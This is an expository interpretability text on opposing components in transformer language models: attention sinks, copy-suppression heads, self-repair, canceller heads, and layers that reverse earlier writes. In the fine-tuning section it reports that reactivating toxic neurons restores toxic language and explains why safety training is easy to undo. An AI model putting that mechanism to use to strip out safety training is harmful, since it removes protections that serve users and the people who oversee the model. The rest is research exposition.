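The best-supported function of massive activations is to help attention heads do nothing when there is nothing useful to copy. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something. In these cases it usually attends to the first token and copies very little from it, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. Massive activations make this easier by giving that token nearly the same normalised vector in every prompt, which heads can learn to recognise.

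*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this by removing the first MLP's write to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The massive activation did not form, and the share of heads with a sink there fell from 85–100% to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, which cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values made no difference, so the model relies on them as constants. The model answers the benchmark questions at later positions, which the first token can influence only through attention, so the damage must have passed through the attention heads.

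However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that zeroing massive activations badly damaged some models and hardly affected others. The damage tended to be worst in models where these activations rise sharply, stay level and then fall sharply near the end of the network, but the pattern was weak and had exceptions such as Gemma-7B.

This evidence concerns the original write. The main explanations for why the network later erases the vector are that doing so frees room in the residual stream, ends a temporary signal, or cleans up a by-product of the architecture and training.

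Freeing room is the least convincing of these explanations. In LLaMA2-7B, the cancellation clears only two of 4,096 entries, on a couple of tokens, when hardly any layers remain to use the space. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the related idea that massive activations arise because a single stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. Vemula's models had one stream that layers could erase and another that they could only add to, and the output was read from the second. Outliers still appeared in the second stream. In the 290-million-parameter version, the largest entry there averaged 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model.

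Vemula concludes that the outliers serve a function and that the model rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer. But the model may have carried the outlier over from the scratch stream. The answer stream gets its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier occupied the same entry in both.

There is good evidence that the *size* of massive activations is a by-product. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different kinds of normalisation. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46% of heads had sinks. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function of each entry reduced the largest activation to 153, while the share of heads with sinks rose to 61% and prediction error stayed about the same. Turning off weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, raised the largest activation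 above 12,000 without improving predictions. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues eliminated the unusually large residual vectors in a toy task by replacing Adam with a simpler training algorithm.

The size might also matter more for training than for the finished model. Because of normalisation, a longer residual vector receives a smaller gradient, the signal used to adjust weights. Large gradients can build up at the first token because many later tokens attend to it. McClendon and colleagues found that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the vector's overall length, with no special role for any single massive entry. This could explain why the values grow, but not why later blocks remove them.

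Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers use attention sinks to limit further mixing, and late layers return to attending to nearby tokens. The late removal of the signal fits this account, because the signal would no longer be needed by then.

The final normalisation is another reason the vector needs to be removed. If the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, remained in the stream at the end, they alone would make the divisor about 46. In the middle layers, about 90% of entries are below roughly 0.6 in size, so dividing by 46 would shrink most other information about the next token to almost nothing. The most plausible account is therefore that the signal is useful, its enormous size is largely a by-product, and that size makes the late cancellation necessary.

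### Applying the four tests

The erasure of L0H2 passes the dependence test, since most of the erasure disappears when the path is blocked. That result also makes chance an unlikely explanation, although Janiak and colleagues did not compare the erasure with a chance baseline. They also did not follow it through training or measure the loss with the path blocked. The missing loss measurement matters more, because L0H2 makes much the same contribution to the four chosen tokens whatever its input, so the later heads may largely be removing a constant that the network never needed.

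The cancellation of massive activations passes the training test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the large values appear about 1,000 steps into the 143,000-step training of two Pythia models, so there is nothing to cancel before then. The cancellation also passes the chance test, at least informally, because independent writes would be very unlikely to match values in the thousands, in the same few entries and with the opposite sign, in one model after another.

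Testing whether the late block's write depends on the early value would require changing that value and measuring the write. If the block responds mainly to the direction of its input, halving the massive value should leave the cancelling write almost unchanged, so the stream would have a large value of the opposite sign. Experiments that zero the value have instead measured the effect on the model's output.

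Those experiments do not settle the loss test either, because they remove the signal before the attention heads can use it. A better test would leave the signal in place through the middle layers and block only the cancelling write. The effect on the final normalisation suggests that the loss would then rise, at least on the affected tokens, and the cancellation would count as deliberate interference. Even then, the cancellation would solve a problem caused by the network's own massive activations, and models with other kinds of normalisation predict just as well without them.

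## Attention heads and neurons that push against the answer

A suppressing component acts on the output, unlike the erasing heads in GELU-4L, so the prediction depends on the balance between it and the components that push the other way. If three heads together add 6 to a token's logit and a fourth subtracts 2, the logit rises by 4. On some prompts the fourth head lowers the logit of the correct token, which makes the head look like a defect.

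### Negative heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two such heads while studying how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, identifies an indirect object. Each test sentence introduces two people, then has one give something to the other. If the sentence introduces Mary and John and stops at "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model prefers the right name on 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits.

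Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to find the heads that act directly on the output. They ran the model on one of these sentences but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, while other heads still received that head's original output. Replacing the contribution of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the preference for the right name. These three are *name mover heads*, which attend to a name and copy it to the output.

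Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 instead strengthened the preference for the right name. These two *negative name mover heads* also attend to names, but they write roughly the opposite of what a copying head would. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' output, the name a head attended to was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge". A language model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. The indirect-object sentences are a poor test of this idea because the model almost never gets them wrong.

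### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. They found one main behaviour, which has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
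3. The head writes against "love", which lowers its logit and leaves more probability for "war".

The second step works because a prediction is a vector in the stream. When earlier components raise the logit of "love", they add some of that token's output direction at the current position. L10H7 turns this into a query, the vector that an attention head compares with every earlier position to determine where it attends. McDougall and colleagues used each token's output direction as the query and compared it with the early representation of every token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, the best match was the token itself.

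L10H7 responds to what the model is predicting rather than to the token it has just read. Tokens matched themselves much less well when the query was a token's early representation instead of its output direction. This comparison matters because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output directions, so a head that only looked for repeated tokens might also pass the previous test.

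The third step is visible in the weights too. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of the output from each of those tokens that lowered that token's logit. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions from normal and compared it with the effect of removing the head's direct contribution. The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

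When a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, certain heads favour the true answer. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, suggests that general copy suppression also explains this behaviour. These heads may be lowering a word's logit because the word appears in the prompt, not because it is false.

### How lowering the right answer can lower the loss

Copy suppression can reduce the average loss even if it often lowers the correct token. Suppose that copying heads give "love" a probability of 90% in contexts where it comes next only 60% of the time, and that one other token gets the rest. The average loss is then

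$$-0.6 \ln 0.9 - 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.98 \text{ nats}.$$

A later head that subtracts 1.8 from the logit of "love" brings its probability down to 60%, and the average loss falls to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}.$$

The head raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51 in the contexts where copying was right and lowers it from 2.30 to 0.92 in the others. In an experiment that includes only the first kind of context, as the indirect-object task nearly does, the head will make every prediction worse.

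McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 lowers the model's loss on web text, mostly through its direct effect on the logits. Half of the benefit comes from the 5% of tokens where the head has the most effect. They sampled from these tokens and found that 80% were cases of copy suppression. In one, the text reads "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", and the head lowers the logit for a second "Adobe" where "passwords" comes next.

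L10H7 therefore passes the loss test on a sample of text like GPT-2's training data, and it passes the dependence test because its attention depends on the earlier prediction. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers entirely control the output of the two negative heads in the indirect-object sentences. L10H7 is the best-supported case so far of interference as a learned way of computing in a language model.

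It is less clear why training produces an opposing head instead of weakening the heads that copy. One possible reason is that several heads copy the same token without reading each other's output, and a later head can read their total and reduce it when it is too high. Another is that suppression protects against dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

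### How suppression develops during training

Copy suppression hurts GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, but it can help other models on the same task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that copy suppression heads support the right answer in Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. Earlier components predict both names strongly, and the heads lower the prediction for the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer. Whether copy suppression helps or hurts on a prompt therefore depends on what the earlier components have predicted.

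Tigges and colleagues found that these heads emerge at around the same time as the ability to do the task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined the timing more closely and found a period in training when copying works but suppression doesn't. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name over the repeated one only 32% of the time, well below chance. Its predictions on ordinary text improved throughout this period. Nine other training runs, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, showed the same dip.

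The errors come partly from heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name, the right name's logit rose by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's. They then traced L8H9, the head that most opposes the wrong name in the finished model, back through training. The finished head places 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and writes strongly against that name. At step 2,000, it placed less than 1% of its attention there and wrote almost nothing against the name. By step 3,000, the share of attention had reached 85% and accuracy was recovering.

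Dahiya and Blondin also copied L8H9's final weights into the model from step 2,000, changing nothing else. The average logit gap went from −0.75, in favour of the wrong name, to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to the finished model's value. The same transplant closed 68% of the distance in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. These results show that what this one head learns is enough to reverse many of the early errors, whereas a before-and-after comparison would show only that suppression appears during training.

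Besides lowering the logit directly, L8H9 may steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Other heads in GPT-2 small that also attend to the name's second mention work this way. There are also at least two possible explanations for why copying is learned before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to correct, or the training data may favour learning copying first. Dahiya and Blondin point out that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training.

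### Self-repair

Like erasure, suppression makes ablation understate what a component had been adding, because the opposition to it disappears too. This is one form of *self-repair*, in which later parts of the network make up for a missing component. Rushing and Nanda define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect, which is its direct logit attribution. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

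McDougall and colleagues measured how much of this compensation comes from copy suppression in the indirect-object task. They ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and recorded how every later head's contribution changed. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of it. Much of the rest came from *backup name mover heads*, which contribute little in a normal run but start to copy the right name when the name movers are ablated.

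Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The amount for a single head varied widely from token to token, and the compensation sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Some of it involves no response from any component. If $S$ is the divisor in the final normalisation and $S'$ is its value after the ablation, then for a head that affects only the output,

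$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is usually smaller than $S$, and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the head contributed 0.5 to an original logit of 15, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so the 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda saw this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel and no component comes after the heads. For one head there, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

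Training probably did not select for self-repair itself. Apart from dropout, nothing in training removes a head, so there is no pressure to compensate for a missing one. Copy suppression explains its share of self-repair without such pressure, because a head that corrects overconfident copying automatically does less when there is less copying. Self-repair is therefore evidence that one component responds to another, but not that the response exists to protect the network from damage.

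### Writers and cancellers

A model doing in-context learning works out a task from examples in its prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied attention heads whose output depends on what those examples show. The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each labeled A or B, and then a fifth pair to label. For example, a prompt might label (3, 5) and (4, 5) as A, label (1, 2) and (2, 3) as B, and ask about (6, 3). If the hidden rule is that a pair is A when its sum exceeds 7, the answer is A.

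The rules came from two families. In the "hierarchical" family, the label depends on whether the first digit is above 3, the second digit is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the digits are equal. In the "modular" family, it depends on whether the sum is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang first used direct logit attribution to pick 20 to 30 candidate heads for each model and task, mainly heads whose contribution changed when the example labels were shuffled. Wang then took pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. For each head, Wang restored its direct contribution from the first prompt while the model ran on the second, and measured how far this moved the answer back toward the first prompt's answer. Wang called a head a *writer* if it moved the answer at least 5% of the way, by a statistically significant amount, and a *canceller* if it moved the answer at least 5%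 in the opposite direction. Across the six combinations of model and task, this gave 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads counted once for each task.

Wang then ablated each group by setting its outputs to zero, using 500 new prompts per combination. The table gives the resulting change, in nats, in the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

| Task and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy without cancellers |
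|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, the two groups cancel almost exactly. An experimenter who ablated all 14 heads together would see no average change and might conclude that the heads don't affect the task. Removing only the cancellers improved accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

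The models are poor at these tasks, so the accuracy figures need some care. If Wang sampled the digits and rules in the prompts evenly, the condition in the rule is false about 61% of the time in the hierarchical family and 71% in the modular one. A model that always gave the label for "false" would then match or beat all six normal accuracies. Part of the gain from removing cancellers could therefore come from a shift towards the more common label. Such a shift would also help explain why removing both groups from the 410M model raised its accuracy on the modular task by 8.4 points while average support for the correct label fell.

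The cancellers also don't seem to respond to the writers. If they did, removing the writers would weaken them too, and the effect of removing both groups would be consistently lower than the sum of the separate effects. Wang found that the two differ by at most 0.09 nats, and the sign of the difference varies between cases. The cancellers respond to the prompt instead. Wang shuffled the information that the most strongly opposing canceller in each case read from different positions, while holding its attention fixed, and this removed 52–83% of its negative contribution.

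### Can a harmful head be deliberate?

A head that hurts one task may still lower the average loss over the training data, which is what the definition depends on. For example, L10H7 pushes against the right answer in the indirect-object task but lowers the loss on web text.

The evidence for the cancellers is of the same kind but weaker. Wang tested the groups found in Pythia-410M on two tasks with real words. On prompts asking for the opposite of a word, removing the hierarchical task's cancellers lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so these heads, which opposed the correct answer on the digit task, supported it here. On prompts asking for a country's capital, the same group still opposed the correct answer slightly. The modular task's cancellers had almost no effect on antonyms.

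These results suggest that "canceller" describes a head's effect on a particular task, not its general function. They leave open why the heads oppose the answer on the digit tasks. The heads might provide a general correction, like copy suppression, that happens to be wrong for these tasks. Or training might have shaped them for something unrelated, such as finding antonyms, in which case their opposition is accidental interference. Made-up rules about pairs of digits are presumably rare in the training data, so training would have put little pressure on the model to remove a small harmful effect on them. Measuring the loss on ordinary text without the cancellers would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if the experiment removed only their direct effect on the logits and left later heads able to read their output.

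### Forbidden words

Sometimes the user wants the model to suppress an answer, as when a prompt forbids a word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer chat model, to complete 2,500 prompts with one word each while forbidding the most natural answer. For example, the model might have to name the capital of France without using "Paris".

The instruction failed more often when the model was more likely to say the forbidden word without it. The word appeared in 5% of responses when its probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. Among the prompts in the higher range, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model's most likely response avoided the word, and by 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the most likely response can contain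 the word only if the word is still likely after the instruction.

Rana used direct logit attribution to see which components were responsible. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit and the MLP raised it. On the harder prompts, attention contributed −1.2 when the model obeyed and −0.8 when it failed, while the MLP contributed +9.7 and +12.4. Most of the difference between success and failure in that layer therefore comes from the MLP, which raises the logit by 2.8 less in the successes, while attention lowers it by only 0.4 more. These are raw logits, so some of the MLP's contribution could be an increase shared by all tokens, which would not affect the prediction.

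An intervention suggests that the last two layers suppress the forbidden word. Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from a run without the instruction, one layer at a time. On prompts where the model had obeyed, replacing it after layer 25 (counting from 0) or earlier raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, so the remaining layers could still suppress the word by reading the instruction from earlier positions. Replacing it after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, compared with 0.38 after the final layer, where the replacement undoes the instruction's whole effect. Replacing only the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10.

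Attention therefore does write against the forbidden word, but this doesn't explain most of the suppression. Obeying the instruction seems to depend largely on the MLPs adding less of the word. Several layers of attention may jointly cause this reduction, since the MLPs read what attention writes, but replacing one layer's output at a time can't show this. Naming the forbidden word in the instruction made it more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

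### Does fine-tuning add opposing writes?

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model to stop unwanted behaviour. If fine-tuning left the original computation in place and added components that oppose it, aligned models would contain a lot of suppression. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what changes when GPT-2 medium learns to avoid toxic language. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

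They first located neurons that promote toxic words by training a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final residual stream, then searching for neurons whose write vectors pointed in the classifier's direction. One such neuron, in layer 19, raises the logits of several swear words and insults. Subtracting its write vector from the last layer's residual stream reduced the toxicity score of the model's responses from 0.453 to 0.305. Training could therefore have reduced toxicity by learning an opposing write of this kind.

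Training found a different one. It reduced the toxicity score to 0.208, but hardly changed any of the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' write vectors, had a cosine above 0.99 with the original. What changed was how strongly those neurons fired. Small adjustments throughout the network added up to a shift $\delta$ in the residual stream. If a neuron reads the stream $x$ along a direction $k$, the shift changes its input from $k \cdot x$ to

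$$k \cdot x + k \cdot \delta.$$

If $k \cdot x$ is 2 and $k \cdot \delta$ is −3, the input falls to −1 and the neuron is almost silent.

Fine-tuning added something that opposes the direction the toxic neurons *read*, rather than the one they *write*. The neurons stay intact but receive less of the input that activates them. Deleting the behaviour would instead have changed the neurons' own weights, and suppressing it at the output would have let them fire and then countered their effect on the logits. Direct logit attribution would show the neurons' contribution shrinking, without a large negative term elsewhere to balance it.

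Lee and colleagues used a simple intervention to activate the toxic neurons again, which brought the toxic language back because the neurons keep their write vectors. They suggest this is why a model's safety training can be so easy to undo. However, the experiment covers one small model and one behaviour. We also cannot tell from the drop in these neurons' activity alone how much of the fall in toxicity they account for, because the same shift could affect other neurons or change the logits directly.

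## Layers that partly reverse the layer before them

Whole layers can write against each other, as individual heads and neurons do. A layer's write is everything its attention block and MLP add to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues found that in most of the language models they examined, layers in the first two-thirds of the network tend to partly reverse the write of the layer just before them, and some do so on nearly every token. They call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. The word "correction" implies that the earlier write was wrong in some way, which is harder to show than that the two writes oppose each other.

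Consistently negative cosines between layers conflict with a common picture of how layers build on one another. Accounts of factual recall, for instance, often describe successive layers adding information about the person or place that a text mentions. A layer that added new information would write roughly at right angles to earlier layers, and one that strengthened existing information would have a positive cosine with them.

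### How widespread the opposition is

Patrawala and colleagues ran models from seven families on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. For each token, they computed the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers, then averaged over the tokens. A 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 496 pairs of layers, 31 of which are pairs of adjacent layers.

In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. It typically ranged from −0.3 to −0.15 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern held across kinds of text and model sizes, and in both base and chat models. Cosines between layers further apart were mostly near zero or positive, and these layers did not oppose each other on average.

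For single tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines between neighbouring layers form two groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1, with a dip near −0.1. Neighbouring layers therefore usually oppose each other, and these cases form a distinct group rather than the tail of one broad distribution. Patrawala and colleagues use the dip as a cutoff, counting a pair of neighbouring layers as a correction on a given token if its cosine is −0.1 or lower.

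The pattern is absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Both designs apply dropout to the output of the attention blocks and MLPs, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason. Dropout would make cancellation less reliable because it randomly zeroes some entries of the cancelling write after the layer has computed it. But the model families differ in many other ways, including their training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that dropout is the cause.

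Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, saw a related pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Using ten school maths problems, they measured the cosine between each layer's write and the whole stream that the layer reads, not just the previous layer's write. The cosines were positive for a short early stretch, then negative for most layers in the first half. Near the middle they became positive again, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. A layer that opposed only the previous layer's write would also have a negative cosine with the stream, but one closer to zero, because that write is only part of the stream.

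Immediate reversal is puzzling if its purpose is to free room in the residual stream. A vector that the next layer removes is available to only one layer, and any later layer could have freed the same room after more components had used the vector. L0H2's output and massive activations both stay in the stream for longer.

### Chance and training

For the second chance baseline described earlier, Patrawala and colleagues compared one layer's write on one token with the next layer's write on a *different* token, using the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where correction is most active. The cosines had a mean of −0.004, which suggests that the opposition depends on both layers writing on the same token. Their standard deviation was 0.033, the spread expected of random vectors in about 940 dimensions rather than the model's 4,096. This is consistent with another of their measurements, that 500 to 800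 directions account for 80% of the variation in a layer's writes. Most corrections have a cosine between −0.25 and −0.15, about 4.5 to 7.5 standard deviations below the baseline's mean.

The near-zero mean matters more than the spread. If each layer wrote a constant vector and the next layer wrote a constant vector opposing it, the cosines would stay negative even with mismatched tokens. They don't, so the second layer must be opposing something specific to the token. This differs from L0H2, where the later heads may largely be removing a constant.

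Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition emerges gradually during training in OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B, as it does in OLMo 7B. They used seven checkpoints for each model and only about 500 tokens of text from a programming tutorial, though they report that using more text made little difference. The opposition kept strengthening even though weight decay was shrinking the weights throughout training. This is weak evidence that the opposition is useful, since writing a vector and then cancelling it presumably takes larger weights than not writing it.

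### Which tokens get corrected most

Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 100 requests for blog posts, memos, essays and similar documents, and counted the corrections on each of about 79,000 tokens. A newline averaged 12.41 corrections out of a possible 31, and "sustainability" averaged 7.63. Digits, brackets, dates and punctuation tended to rank near the top, and ordinary words such as "learning" and "therapy" near the bottom. The token "202", which begins years such as 2024, had the highest average, 16.66.

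The proposed explanation is that the most corrected tokens are those whose meaning depends most on context. The token "202" could be part of a year or a price, and a newline means almost nothing by itself. If this is right, corrections should also become more common later in a text, where there is more context. In 2,000 long documents, tokens had about one more correction for each additional 1,000 tokens of text before them.

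The word list is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the most corrected tokens, including "Jul" and "Today", each appear exactly 100 times. They evidently come from the fixed text that opens every conversation, so each amounts to a single observation. Other high-ranking words include "such", "make" and "over", and it isn't obvious that these depend on context more than "learning" does.

The marker that opens every text had no corrections in Llama and one in Gemma 2 2B. Patrawala and colleagues take this as an extreme case of their explanation, because the first token has no context. But massive activations form at the first token, and their effect on normalisation leaves the next layer with little to respond to, which would also produce a count near zero.

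### MLPs and attention

Patrawala and colleagues repeated the cosine measurements for attention blocks and MLPs separately. Attention blocks mostly reinforce one another. MLPs write against the previous layer's MLP and against the attention blocks in the same and previous layers. Attention blocks also write against the previous layer's MLP.

MLPs therefore do most of the opposing, although attention takes part and may supply the context that determines what an MLP removes. If attention brings in context so that the MLP can correct an earlier write, it is not obvious why the MLP also writes against the attention block in the same layer. The MLP may use what attention has just brought in and then remove it, as neurons that write nearly the opposite of what they read would do.

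### Scaling the earlier write

Two neighbouring layers read nearly the same stream, so they could write opposing vectors without the second responding to the first. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the length of the first layer's write in the second layer's input. If $x$ is the stream before the first layer writes and $a$ is its write, the second layer normally reads $x + a$. In the experiment it reads

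$$x + (1+\alpha)\,a,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At −1 the write is missing, at 0 the input is normal, and at 1 the write is doubled. They then measured the cosine between $a$ and what the second layer wrote.

The cosine became more negative as $\alpha$ rose, nearly linearly, in all the layers where correction is active, so layer correction passes the dependence test. With the write missing, the cosine turned positive in many cases, mostly in early layers, which means the second layer was supplying some of the missing vector. This resembles the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda studied, though a stream with one layer's write missing is unlike anything the model saw in training.

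When the researchers made the earlier write much longer, with $\alpha$ above 2, the opposition began to weaken. Normalisation may contribute, because if $a$ already makes up most of the stream, lengthening it further hardly changes the normalised vector that the layer reads.

The test doesn't show what the second layer is responding to. Its input is the sum of all earlier writes, and nothing marks which part came from the layer before. Patrawala and colleagues think it more likely that the layer removes certain directions and not others, whichever layer wrote them. This could also explain why only neighbouring layers oppose each other. By the time a third layer reads the stream, the second would already have removed those directions from the first layer's write, leaving only the parts that layers tend not to remove.

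### Which parts of the write are reversed

To find those directions, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's *Jacobian*, a matrix $J$ that describes how the layer's write changes when its input changes slightly. If the normal write is $b$ and the input changes by a small vector $\Delta$, the new write is approximately

$$b + J\Delta.$$

The layer opposes the change if $\Delta \cdot J\Delta$ is negative. This number stays the same if we replace $J$ with its symmetrised version, $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^\top)$, where $J^\top$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors $q_1, q_2, \dots$ at right angles to one another. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only rescales it, by a number called its eigenvalue $\lambda$. With eigenvectors of length 1,

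$$\Delta \cdot J\Delta = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k \cdot \Delta)^2.$$

Each direction therefore contributes separately. If a direction's eigenvalue is −1, the layer subtracts one unit for each extra unit in that direction, which fully reverses the addition. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, the layer adds another half unit, and if it is 0, the layer neither opposes nor reinforces the direction.

Suppose the first layer writes $a = 2q_1 + q_2$, where $q_1$ has eigenvalue −1 and $q_2$ has eigenvalue 0.5. To keep the example simple, assume that $J$ is already symmetric and that the approximation holds for the whole write. The second layer responds with $-2q_1 + 0.5q_2$, and the stream is left with $1.5q_2$. The first part of the write has disappeared and the second has grown by half. The cosine between the write and the response is

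$$\frac{2(-2) + 1(0.5)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{4.25}} \approx -0.76.$$

Now suppose the second layer also adds new content of length 7.5 at right angles to both directions. The stream still holds $1.5q_2$ from the original write, but the second layer's write is much longer, and the cosine becomes

$$\frac{-3.5}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{4.25 + 7.5^2}} \approx -0.20.$$

An average cosine of −0.2 can therefore result from the complete reversal of part of a write, or from a much milder change. If the second layer's write is as long as the first's and consists of $-0.2a$ and new content, the cosine is again −0.2, but every part of $a$ has shrunk by only a fifth. Csordás and colleagues note the same limitation in their measurements, where the cosine doesn't reveal new features that a layer adds while erasing old ones. The projection ratio used for GELU-4L would be more informative because new content doesn't affect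 it. It is −0.7 in the first example, with or without the new content, and −0.2 in the second.

The Jacobian can show whether the second layer shrinks the whole write or reverses only some directions. For 50 pairs of neighbouring writes that counted as corrections, Patrawala and colleagues found the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to the first layer's write and plotted their eigenvalues. The plot had a larger peak near −1 and a smaller one near 0.5. For 50 pairs that did not count as corrections, it had a single peak at 0. If the second layer were shrinking the whole write, the eigenvalues would cluster around one mildly negative value. In a typical case, then, the second layer reverses some directions completely and reinforces others.

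Those 50 directions account for just over 15% of the squared length of the write, so most of it lies outside the plot. Patrawala and colleagues have also described the balance between correction and reinforcement differently. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they refer to a "small subspace" that the layer corrects, while in the 2026 version they call the reinforced part the smaller one. Across all directions, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative.

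Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, report a compatible result from exact Jacobians of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their Jacobians cover the full step from one layer's input to the next, including the part of the stream that carries over unchanged. In layers 5 to 19, only 17–30% of the eigenvalues of this step expand a change in the stream, and the rest shrink it or leave it the same size. Correction is strongest in roughly the same layers.

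However, their work also shows how much symmetrising leaves out. About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, so the layer rotates changes from one direction into another as well as stretching or shrinking them. A random matrix of the same size would have about 99%, so this percentage isn't itself a sign of training. They also measured how closely the directions a layer is most sensitive to match the directions it responds in. The score would be 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance. When they excluded the carried-over part of the stream, it was below about 0.20 in every layer.

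The symmetrised matrix $S$ omits the rotational part of $J$. If $J$ in the worked example also added $q_2$ to the response for each unit of $q_1$ in the write, and $-q_1$ for each unit of $q_2$, the eigenvalues of $S$ and the dot product between the write and the response would stay the same. But the response would become $-3q_1 + 2.5q_2$, leaving $-q_1 + 3.5q_2$ in the stream instead of $1.5q_2$. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore describes only the response along that direction to a write in that direction, and what remains of a whole write also depends on the rotation.

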